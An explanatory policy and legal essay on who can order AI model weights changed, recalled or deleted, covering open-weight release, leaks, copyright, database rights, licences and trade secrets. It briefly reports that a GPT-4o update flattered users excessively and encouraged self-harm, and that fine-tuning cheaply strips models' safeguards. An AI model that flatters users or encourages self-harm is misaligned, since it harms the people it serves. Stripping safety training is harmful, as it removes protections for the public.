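# Who can order an AI model changed, recalled or deleted when no one may own its weights

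## What model weights are, how copies spread, and what an order can demand

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude runs from a very large file of numbers called its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open models, defines weights as the parameters that set how a model "prioritises different aspects of its input data". During training, a computer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. They are enough to run it when used with the model's architecture, which describes how the numbers combine. No single number means much alone, so an engineer cannot remove what the model learned about nerve agents by finding and deleting a passage in the file.

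Courts, regulators and developers sometimes want a model changed, withdrawn or destroyed, perhaps because its developer had no right to use the training data or because the model helps people do serious harm. For most objects, they would go to the owner. But several legal scholars argue that weights have no owner, and copies can be on thousands of machines in dozens of countries. It is therefore unclear who can give such an order or who would have to obey it.

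### Hosted models, open-weight models and leaks

Developers choose how much access to give to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may take and reuse. The main legal difference is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model's weights stay on the operator's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them.

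"Open-weight" does not mean "open source". Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and code. They also often attach their own licence terms, which can limit commercial use, redistribution, or the use of the model to train a competitor, according to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley.

A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model altogether. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. When the security team at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, investigated a break-in, it had to leave the commercial hosted services to read its own breach logs, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. It used GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model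 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The provider of a hosted model decides what customers may do with it, but no provider could decide that for a copy on Hugging Face's own machines.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Z.ai, which itself publishes open weights, co-wrote the framework. For a later model, GLM-5.3, the company let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings before it published the weights, which is about the last point at which a developer can still decide not to release them.

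Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent passes files directly between users' computers, so there is no central server to switch off. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. That June, two US senators complained in a letter to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

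Whoever posted LLaMA may well have received it with Meta's permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weights being stolen from a developer's servers as of December 2025, but its experts doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Why copying is easy

The size of a weights file follows from a short sum: the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the file), times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each:

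70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB.

Most of that precision is dispensable. Engineers routinely round the numbers off so that each takes fewer bits, a process called quantization, usually at some cost in quality. At four bits the sum becomes:

70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB.

Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* gives the same two figures for a real model, Meta's Llama 3 70B. Actual four-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling information. One common format uses about 4.8 bits per weight, according to SitePoint, a website for software developers, which makes the file 42 GB.

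Running a big model well takes powerful hardware, but almost anyone can store and share its weights. A one-terabyte drive holds seven copies of the 140 GB file. At one gigabit per second, the full file downloads in about 19 minutes and the 35 GB version in under five. Training a leading model, by comparison, costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's records, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so the number of separate copies is unknown. The site has kept growing, and Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, put it at more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026. One Hugging Face account, named "backups", has kept copies of other developers' models, including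 a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 685 billion parameters, which would take up about 343 GB if stored at four bits per parameter.

### Derivative models

Many of the files in circulation are altered copies. Anyone who has the weights can train them a little further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might do this to get better medical notes, and a hobbyist to get a model that writes in Welsh. People can also compress the weights or merge two models into one. Each of these changes produces a derivative model, which behaves differently from the original but keeps most of what the original learned.

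Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. They note that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. One competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without needing the skill to make it, as Tse and colleagues point out.

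Derivatives make it hard to specify what an order covers. A derivative is a new file, often under a new name, so an automatic search for exact copies of the original will miss it. Researchers have had some success in working out from weights alone which model descends from which. But if an order names only the original, people can still dispute whether it covers the models derived from it.

### Four things an order can demand

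People speak loosely of "shutting down" or "recalling" a model. An order can in fact ask for four quite different things.

An order can require an operator to stop serving the model. The operator switches off the service and every customer loses access at once, wherever they are. The weights stay on disk, so the operator can resume later if a court or regulator allows it.

An order to stop supplying the model applies to the file itself. To comply, a developer takes down its download page or a hub removes the file. In product law, a measure that stops further supply is called a withdrawal. When a hosting service removes a file after a notice or an order, the removal is called a takedown. Both make new copies harder to get, but existing copies keep working.

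An order to change the model might require training it further to refuse certain requests, or adding a filter that blocks certain answers. A filter is a separate program, so anyone who has the weights can run them without it. Further training alters the weights themselves, though later fine-tuning may undo the change.

A deletion order makes the most drastic demand, which is to destroy copies. To have much effect, it has to cover backups and perhaps derivatives. Compliance is hard to check because the absence of files on one machine doesn't show that no copies exist elsewhere. A recall seeks the return or disabling of what a supplier has already handed over. For weights, that would mean asking holders to destroy their copies or replace them with altered ones.

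All four demands work on particular copies, because nothing connects one copy to another. A downloaded model can run without contacting its developer and has no built-in way to receive a correction. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues later found was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but anyone who preferred the old one could have kept it.

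The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from the big websites is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated people can find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. How much removal helps therefore depends on whether the dangerous users are casual or motivated.

### Ownership, intellectual property and public power

Three kinds of legal authority could lie behind these demands, and arguments about AI models often run them together.

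Ownership is the most familiar form of legal control. The owner of a bicycle may ride it, sell it or scrap it, and may get it back from a thief. Ownership in this sense applies to a particular thing, so a company that owns a hard drive does not necessarily own the numbers stored on it.

An intellectual property right lets its holder control certain uses of information by other people. A novelist with copyright can stop a stranger from printing the book, even though the novelist owns none of the copies on readers' shelves. Legislatures attach conditions to these rights, so copyright requires a work of authorship and trade secret law requires a secret. If weights don't meet the conditions for a right, the developer does not have that right, however much it spent on training.

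Public power does not depend on ownership. A food safety authority can order contaminated cheese off the shelves no matter who owns the cheese or the rights to its recipe. The authority acts under a statute, which controls people's conduct and sets out who may give the order, to whom, and on what grounds. Public power also has limits that property does not. An owner can generally claim a stolen bicycle back from whoever has it, but an official can act only against the people the statute covers, and usually only within one country's borders.

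Private rights and public authority overlap somewhat, because a private right has little effect until a court uses the state's power to enforce it. The source of the authority still matters, because a private claimant can choose to do nothing or settle for money, while a regulator may be able to act when no developer has complained, and even against the developer's wishes.

Export controls, the laws on what may leave a country, are one way governments can exercise power over model weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The broader question is how much power public authorities still have over what people do with copies of a model if nobody owns its weights or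 holds an intellectual property right in them.

### One model, five holders

The answer depends on the copy. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters. Some months later, people discover that the model gives expert help with breaking into computer networks once someone has fine-tuned away its safeguards. By then, five parties hold the weights.

| Holder | What it does with the weights | What an order could require |
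|---|---|---|
| The developer | Keeps the original and runs a hosted service | Stop serving, stop supplying, change or destroy its own copies |
| A model hub | Stores the file for anyone to download | Stop supplying the file, destroy the stored copy |
| A cloud company | Runs the model for paying customers | Stop serving, switch to a changed version, destroy its copy |
| A business | Runs a downloaded copy on its own machines | Stop running it for staff, switch to a changed version, destroy its copy |
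| An anonymous person abroad | Keeps a copy on a private computer and may share it | Any of the four on paper, but someone must first identify the person |

The last column covers only what each holder can physically do, not whether any law lets someone demand it. The business and the cloud company are both common types of holder. Cooley describes firms that run open-weight models in-house so that sensitive data never leaves their premises, and "managed inference providers" that run models for customers who would rather not do it themselves.

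The weights could have reached the hub in two ways. In the first, the developer never meant to release the model, but an intruder copied the weights from its servers and posted them on the hub. The other three holders found them there, perhaps without knowing where they came from. In the second, the developer itself published the weights on the hub under a licence, and everyone else copied them with its permission.

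The file on the anonymous person's computer is identical, and equally dangerous, whether the weights were stolen or deliberately released. The developer's legal position may be very different. After a theft, it can argue that it kept the weights secret and that nobody had permission to copy them. After a deliberate release, it can rely only on the terms of its licence.

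## Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence gets most of its legal force from an underlying right, such as copyright. A novelist can enforce copyright against a translator who goes beyond the terms of a licence, and also against a stranger who never asked for one. If a developer has no comparable right in its model's weights, its licence is at best a contract with the people who accepted it.

The main US intellectual property statutes do not define model weights, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a legal guide by the law firm Sidley Austin. Lawyers therefore have to fit weights into categories designed for books, inventions and lists.

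### Authorship and originality in US law

US copyright law protects original works of authorship recorded in a lasting form. Weights meet the recording requirement because they are stored on disk. The dispute is over whether they are original works of authorship.

In the leading case on authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the US Copyright Office. He named as its sole author the Creativity Machine, a system he had built. The Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

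The ruling is narrow because the court did not consider Thaler's other argument, that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine. He had given up that argument at the Copyright Office. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, predicts little practical effect, since an applicant can name "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence" as the author. A developer claiming copyright in weights would presumably name its engineers, not its training software. *Thaler* does not settle whether the engineers would have contributed enough to count as authors.

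The originality rule comes from a dispute over telephone directories. Rural Telephone, a small Kansas company, published its subscribers' names and numbers, and a rival publisher, Feist, copied many of them. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Rural had no copyright in its white pages. A work is original only if it was created independently and with at least a little creativity. Facts don't qualify because nobody authored them, and an alphabetical list of subscribers is too obvious to count. Rural's effort in compiling the list made no difference. By the same rule, a developer cannot get a copyright merely by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

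*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, applies these rules to weights most fully. Training starts from random numbers, and an algorithm then adjusts them, billions at a time. People choose the data and the method, but nobody chooses the value of any particular weight. Henderson and Lemley compare this with the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated pictures and text. The Office likened a prompt to instructions to a commissioned artist, because the user describes what the picture should show and the machine determines how to show it. Henderson and Lemley reason that if a prompt is too remote from the picture to make its writer the author, a choice of training data is at least as remote from an individual weight.

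The other argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. Weights look very much like a procedure, since they determine how a computer turns an input into an output.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes when it runs an ordinary program, even though it is functional and hardly anyone can read it. One could therefore argue that weights should be protected too. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is protected for what a programmer wrote in a readable language, which a compiler then translated. Weights are not translated from any comparable human text.

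Unlike the weights, the small program that loads and runs them is written by people, who may well have copyright in it. But that copyright gives a developer little control, because several interchangeable programs can run the same weights, so someone who has the weights can avoid the developer's code altogether.

### The choices developers make

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley starts from the creative decisions that developers make. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that a model has no author if an engineer applies a standard algorithm and a well-known architecture to an existing dataset, because the result involves too little creativity. They think other models could be creative enough to have an author.

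One argument from Lee and colleagues starts with the training data. A team that selects and arranges the data with enough originality may have a copyright in the collection. If the team assembled it specifically to train one model, they suggest, the law might treat the model as the finished work, much as it treats a film, rather than the far larger stock of raw footage, as the work. Their case for fine-tuning is stronger, because someone who fine-tunes a model usually has particular outputs in mind and keeps training until the model produces them. Lee and colleagues see this as the kind of link between human choices and the resulting material that is typical of authorship.

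Photography offers some support for copyright in weights. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde. Light and chemicals formed the image, but the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and lighting. A developer might argue that weights can likewise be copyrighted even though its engineers didn't set each one.

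The comparison fails because an engineer's choices show up in how the model behaves, whereas Wilde's pose is visible in the photograph itself and an editor's choice of shots is visible in the film. The training algorithm sets the particular numbers. If the engineer trains the same model twice on the same data from different random starting numbers, the two files will contain different weights even though the models may behave much alike. Section 102(b) is likely to exclude the behaviour from copyright to the extent that it consists of useful abilities, such as translating contracts or finding bugs. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that originality in a process does not guarantee copyright in what it produces.

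The data argument has a further problem when applied to large general models. Henderson and Lemley point out that many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything a program can scrape from the web is hardly a creative selection. The best candidate for copyright is probably a small model that a writer has fine-tuned on dialogues composed to give it a particular comic personality. Even then, the writer would have a far better claim to the dialogues than to the weights.

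A developer could try something more contrived: train the model to memorise text that the developer owns, and then claim the weights as a compressed copy of that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would want to win this argument, because authors and publishers are using the same one against AI companies. (Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite answers on whether weights can contain other people's works, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.)

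These claims are worth taking seriously even though any copyright would be "thin", meaning it would cover only a few human contributions and prohibit little besides close copying. Everyone who downloads a weights file makes an exact copy, so even a thin copyright might be enforceable against everyone who has the original file. It would be much harder to enforce against a heavily altered derivative.

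### What courts have decided

Chambers reports that no US court had squarely established copyright in model weights by September 2026, and considers such copyright unlikely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also finds no settled precedent. The claim that nobody owns weights is therefore a well-supported prediction of how American judges would rule. A US claimant must generally seek registration before suing for infringement, so the Copyright Office would probably be the first to judge a developer's claim.

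Developers have mostly acted as though they held copyright in the weights. Lee and colleagues note that many of them publish models under licences that make sense only if they have rights to license. Meta's takedown requests over LLaMA rested on the same assumption, but Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

A Chinese court has protected a model's weights without treating them as copyright works. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had used artists' hand-drawn examples to train a model that turns people's selfies and videos into cartoon characters. The photo app B612 then introduced a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found their architectures and parts of their weights nearly identical, and B612's operator, Yiruike, produced no evidence of substantial differences.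 On March 31, 2025, the court upheld an earlier judgment against Yiruike under China's unfair competition law, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

Douyin won because it had invested heavily in the model and a business had taken it without permission. That reasoning works well against a competitor, but it would be hard to extend to the anonymous person in the five-holder case, who keeps a copy on a private computer and competes with nobody.

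### The UK rule on computer-generated works

British law gives developers an argument for owning the weights that American law lacks. When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work without a human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work as its author. A developer that collects the data, rents the computers and runs the training fits that description rather well. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years.

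The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the drafters wanted to protect such things as statistical data, weather maps and the outputs of expert systems, an early form of AI. A table of statistics is much closer to a weights file than a picture like *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* is.

A court would still have to accept that a file of weights is a literary work, presumably as a table, compilation or program, and that it is original. British courts now take "original" to mean that a work expresses its author's own intellectual creation and personal touch, and it is unclear how a work with no human author could meet that test. The government sees the contradiction but thinks a court would be unlikely to conclude that the section can never apply, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect. No case law settles the point. India, New Zealand, Hong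 Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, also largely untested.

In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection. It saw no evidence that the section still encourages investment, and 78% of those who answered the relevant questions in its online survey opposed keeping it. Most of the discussion concerned what AI systems produce, such as text and images. OpenAI, for example, said the change would not affect it because it claims no copyright in its models' outputs. But repeal would also remove a British developer's best argument that it owns its model's weights.

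### The EU database right

EU Directive 96/9 lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. This right is separate from copyright and does not require creativity. The United States has no equivalent.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights could qualify. The first requirement is a collection of independent materials that users can access individually. A single weight is easy to look up but seems worthless on its own. The article responds that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly, even applying the term to a topographical map, and that the separate items may only need to be valuable to some interested person.

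The investment requirement is harder. In 2004 the Court of Justice considered whether the bookmaker William Hill could use the British Horseracing Board's information about forthcoming races. It held that money spent finding existing material and collecting it in a database counts towards the right, but money spent creating the material does not. The Board had drawn up the lists of runners itself, so that cost did not count.

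A developer spends its money on a training process that produces numbers nobody had before, which looks like creation. One of the article's two answers is that the numbers already existed, both in the abstract and in some sense in the training data, so training merely collects and organises them. But the horses' names also existed before the Board made its lists. The Board created the fact that a particular horse would run in a particular race, and training similarly creates the assignment of a particular value to a particular place in the model. If it is enough that the separate ingredients already existed, the court's distinction excludes almost nothing.

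The other answer is that training is an investment in *presenting* existing data in a new structure. This seems more promising, but a court would have to regard the weights as a rearrangement of the training material. Users can't normally look up a training document in the weights, and a developer facing copyright suits has little reason to argue that they can.

If a court did accept the argument, the right would last 15 years, and substantial new investment in changing the contents could start a new term. The right could also apply against people who fine-tune the model and distribute the result, provided a substantial part of the original remains. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold it, so a developer in Paris could have a claim over its weights that developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou lacked over very similar files.

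### Patents and property in information

Chambers considers weights unlikely to be patentable on their own because US courts have held that bare numerical values fall outside the categories of things a patent can cover. A developer may be able to patent a new architecture or training method if it makes a specific technical improvement, but applying ordinary machine learning to a new subject is not enough. A patent on an architecture might be useful against a company that runs the model commercially, but it would not protect the particular weights. The developer would also have to disclose how the invention works.

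English law has traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things people can physically possess, such as a bicycle, and rights they can enforce only through legal action, such as a debt. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a digital thing can be personal property even if it fits neither category. The Act does not list what qualifies, so the courts have to decide.

The Act is mainly useful for assets such as bitcoin. If Alice transfers a bitcoin to Bob, she no longer has it, but if she sends him a weights file, they both have a copy. The Law Commission, the official body whose work led to the Act, regarded this exclusivity as a basic feature of property and did not think pure information had it. An English court could perhaps be persuaded to treat weights as property, but that would be a large step, and the Act does not require it.

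English courts have long distinguished information from the object that carries it. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a university student obtained an exam paper in advance, intending to return it after reading the questions. The university owned the sheet of paper, but the court held that the student had not stolen the confidential information on it, because information was not property under the Theft Act.

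### What a licence is worth

If American judges find no copyright in weights, as most of these writers expect, a developer that publishes a model under a licence could not sue people simply for copying or altering the file without permission. It would have to show that the person it is suing made a contract and broke it.

Most US courts will hold users to terms that a website displays prominently, and the official download pages for Meta's Llama models require people to click to accept the terms. A business that downloads the weights there is probably bound. But people often upload the same files elsewhere with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never see the terms. A contract binds only the parties to it, whereas IP rights, as Henderson and Lemley point out, apply against everyone.

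A developer's licence can say that permission ends if the user breaks its rules. This is a serious threat if copyright protects the weights, because a user without permission has to stop copying them. Otherwise, the law never required permission, and the developer can get only what a court will award for breach of contract.

Even a contract that someone has clearly accepted may fail in the United States. Contract law is mostly state law, and federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", state law where Congress has said so or where the two conflict. Section 301 of the Copyright Act pre-empts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, such as a right to stop someone from reproducing a text. Courts usually ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

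Courts disagree about whether a promise is an extra element that saves a contract claim from preemption by copyright law. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) concerned telephone listings, which had little chance of copyright protection after *Feist*. ProCD sold a database of listings on disc under a licence that forbade commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the data online commercially. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract affects only those who agree to it, while a copyright affects everyone. The decision strongly supports a developer that wants to enforce a licence for weights in which it has no copyright.

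The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, complained that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court rejected its contract claim, holding that it was really an attempt to control reproduction, which copyright law governs.

Several courts have held that the Copyright Act can override a contract about material even when copyright does not protect that material. They reasoned that Congress left facts, ideas and methods unprotected so that people could use them, and that companies would undo that choice if they could restore the missing rights through standard terms. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, in California, used a related argument in a suit that X, formerly Twitter, had brought against a company called Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. He ruled that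 X could not use contract and other state-law claims to create a private copyright system covering posts that it did not own. He distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so a developer that signed an individual agreement with a large customer would be in a better position.

Whether courts would enforce a model licence depends on the term. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the least likely to be enforced, because they restrict copying and competition. A ban on commercial use resembles the one in *ProCD*, and courts that follow that decision might enforce it. Rules against harassment, fraud or malicious code are the most likely to be enforced, since they concern harmful conduct more than copying.

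The terms that matter most for a dangerous model are also the ones courts are most likely to uphold, but they may do little to stop someone planning a cyberattack. That person can take a copy from a site that never shows the terms, and is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract anyway. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, although people were openly breaching them by using image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people. The San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that used altered open models to make such pictures. He relied on California's law on unfair business practices and did not need to own any weights.

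Some developers have given up this kind of control by choice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* notes that Alibaba mostly publishes its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and that the model pages don't refer to the company's separate usage policy. Apache 2.0 lets people use, alter and share the licensed material for almost any purpose. Even if Alibaba owned full copyright in the weights, it would have trouble objecting to what someone did with a model released on those terms.

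Contracts are far more effective for hosted models. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how AI companies sell access to a service, limit the customer's share to the immediate answers, and keep everything else. The essay urges courts to examine these contracts closely before enforcing them, because they in effect recreate property rights that copyright law does not grant. But a company that hosts its model rarely needs a court, since it can cut off the customer's access.

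### Unowned facts

It is tempting to sum all this up by calling weights unowned facts. Both words are slightly wrong.

Model weights are not facts in the way that the listings in Rural's telephone directory were. Each listing gave a subscriber's actual number, so anyone who compiled the list accurately would have written the same digits. Training a model from a different random start gives different weights, and neither set is more correct. It is a fact that Llama's file has a certain value at a certain place, but this doesn't make the weights facts, any more than the fact that *Hamlet* begins with the words "Who's there?" makes the play a fact. If weights fall outside US copyright, it is because no person wrote them or because they are functional.

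In Europe, a developer that describes its weights as existing information gathered from data strengthens its claim to a database right, which rewards people for obtaining data, but weakens its claim to copyright, which rewards them for creating something. Stressing how much its engineers created helps the copyright claim and hurts the database claim.

Even if no one owns a model's weights, someone owns every disk that stores them. The owner of a data centre can wipe its drives, and a thief who takes one has stolen property, whatever the legal status of the files on it. An intruder who copies weights from a server may be guilty of a computer crime even if the weights belong to no one. Someone who wants a copy destroyed will often find it more useful to know who controls the machine than who might own the model.

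### When the developer no longer exists

The distinction between the numbers and the things around them has practical consequences when a company fails. Suppose the developer in the five-holder case was an English company that ran out of money. A liquidator would normally try to sell anything valuable before the company was dissolved. Any property and rights it still had at dissolution would generally pass to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods, under section 1012 of the Companies Act 2006. The Crown may refuse to keep them.

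If the company owned its servers, the Crown gets them, along with the copies of the weights stored on them. It also gets any copyright in the training code and any rights the company had under its contracts. The weights do not pass separately, because on the view that they are unowned, there is no property in them to pass. The Crown could wipe the drives it received, but it would have no claim to the copies on the model hub or on anyone else's computer.

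Many AI companies rent their computers from cloud companies, which own the disks. If such an AI company were dissolved, the Crown would receive at most its rights under the storage contract. If nobody paid the bill, the cloud company would probably delete the files, which could destroy the last copy of a model that the developer had kept secret. A published model would keep running on other people's machines, with nobody left to correct it.

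The Crown might inherit the right to enforce the licence against a business that had accepted it while the company existed. But someone who downloaded the model after the company ceased to exist could hardly have made a contract with it.

If section 9(3) applies to weights, however, the developer would have owned a copyright in them. That copyright would pass to the Crown, which could in principle sue people in the UK for making unauthorised copies. It seems unlikely that anyone in government has planned for the Crown to acquire AI models this way. Section 9(3) was written in 1988 and is now proposed for repeal, but it could decide whether anyone has a private right over every British copy of a defunct company's model.

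### Suing one holder at a time

With a copyright in the weights, a developer that still existed could bring the same basic claim against every holder of the file. It could argue that the hub, the cloud company, the business and the anonymous person had each copied its work without permission, and it would not have to prove that any of them had signed a contract or known about a theft. It would still have to deal with national borders, legal costs and the difficulty of finding the anonymous person. If it had published the weights under a permissive licence, it might have no case.

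If the developer doesn't own the weights, it needs a separate reason to sue each person or business that has a copy. It may have a contract claim against a business that clicked "agree" on the official page. If the weights leaked, it may be able to rely on having kept them secret, which is how most developers of hosted models protect their weights in practice. It may have no claim against a stranger who downloaded a published model from someone else's page.

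Public authorities lose much less if no one owns the weights, except where a statute applies only to property. In *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), for example, a US appeals court held that the government could not use its power over foreign property to sanction software that nobody could own or control. A legislature can avoid this problem, as California did in its AI Transparency Act. The Act requires large AI companies to make their licensees preserve a hidden label in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the label. The licensee must then stop using the system, whether or not the developer had any copyright to license, because the duty comes from the statute. But the duty applies only to licensees, and a person who took the weights from an unofficial copy may never have become one.

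## Trade secret remedies after a leak

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because other people do not have it. The information needs no author and can be purely functional, so the main objections to copyright in weights do not apply. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because other intellectual property law protects them so little. But the protection lasts only as long as the secret, so a developer whose weights have leaked may have only hours to stop them spreading before they become generally available.

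### What a developer must prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in US federal court over stolen secrets. Nearly every state has its own law with very similar definitions, based on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known, and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

Value is usually easy to prove, because a competitor that obtained the weights of a leading hosted model could offer the same service without paying to train the model. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's article *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for ChatGPT-5 and considers the weights of leading models to meet the definition of a trade secret. *Shadow Derivatives* says only that weights "may or may not" qualify.

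Whether a developer made reasonable efforts to keep its weights secret depends on facts such as whether it encrypted them, limited which employees could reach them, and required confidentiality agreements. Sharing weights with outsiders who promise to keep them secret does not necessarily end the protection. But Meta would have had a harder case over LLaMA than a developer that never shared its weights outside the company. Nellis reports in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that, after the leak, Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and said it would keep releasing its models to approved researchers. Anyone Meta sued could have asked how carefully it vetted applicants and what they had promised.

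The developer must also show misappropriation, meaning that someone wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used the secret. Improper ways of getting a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Breaking into a server is clearly improper. Reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made, is not improper in itself, and neither is discovering the same information independently.

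Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, is a harder case than theft of a file. A distilled model has its own, different weights, so an order to destroy copies of the original file would not cover it. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft of trade secrets* (2026) reports that US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of stealing trade secrets through distillation.

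Trade secret statutes call the claimant an "owner", and the US Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property that the government may not take without compensation. Weights are still not property in the way a physical object is, because a rival who independently arrived at the same numbers could use them freely, and the owner's right ends when the weights are no longer secret.

### Before the weights spread

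If an employee has copied a model's weights to a laptop but has not yet passed them on, the developer can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. This would forbid the employee from using or disclosing the weights until the court holds a hearing. The developer can then seek an injunction, a similar order that lasts longer.

Courts can act quickly. In *Juries.AI, Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025), a company that makes an AI jury simulator sued its cofounder on November 24, asking the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to stop him using its confidential information and to make him return it. The court granted a restraining order against him. On December 19 the judge entered a permanent injunction that both sides had agreed to, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025).

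A court can also require "affirmative actions" to protect a secret under 18 U.S.C. 1836 (*Civil proceedings*). A judge could presumably order the employee to delete the weights and let an expert check the laptop. There is precedent for other kinds of file. One U.S. District Court ruling cites a 2018 case in which a judge made the defendant return or delete confidential information.

Some people would respond to such an order by hiding a copy. For them the Act provides *ex parte* seizure, in which officers take the property before its holder has had any chance to answer in court. It is available only in "extraordinary circumstances", and the judge must find that:

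- an ordinary order would be inadequate because the person would evade or ignore it;
- immediate and irreparable injury will occur without a seizure;
- refusing the seizure would harm the applicant more than granting it would harm the target's legitimate interests, and substantially more than it would harm any third party;
- the applicant will probably succeed in showing that the information is a trade secret and that the target took it by improper means, or conspired to;
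- the target actually possesses the secret and the property that officers would seize;
- the application describes that property reasonably precisely and, as far as possible, says where it is;
- the target, or someone working with the target, would destroy, move or hide the property if warned;
- the applicant has not publicised the request.

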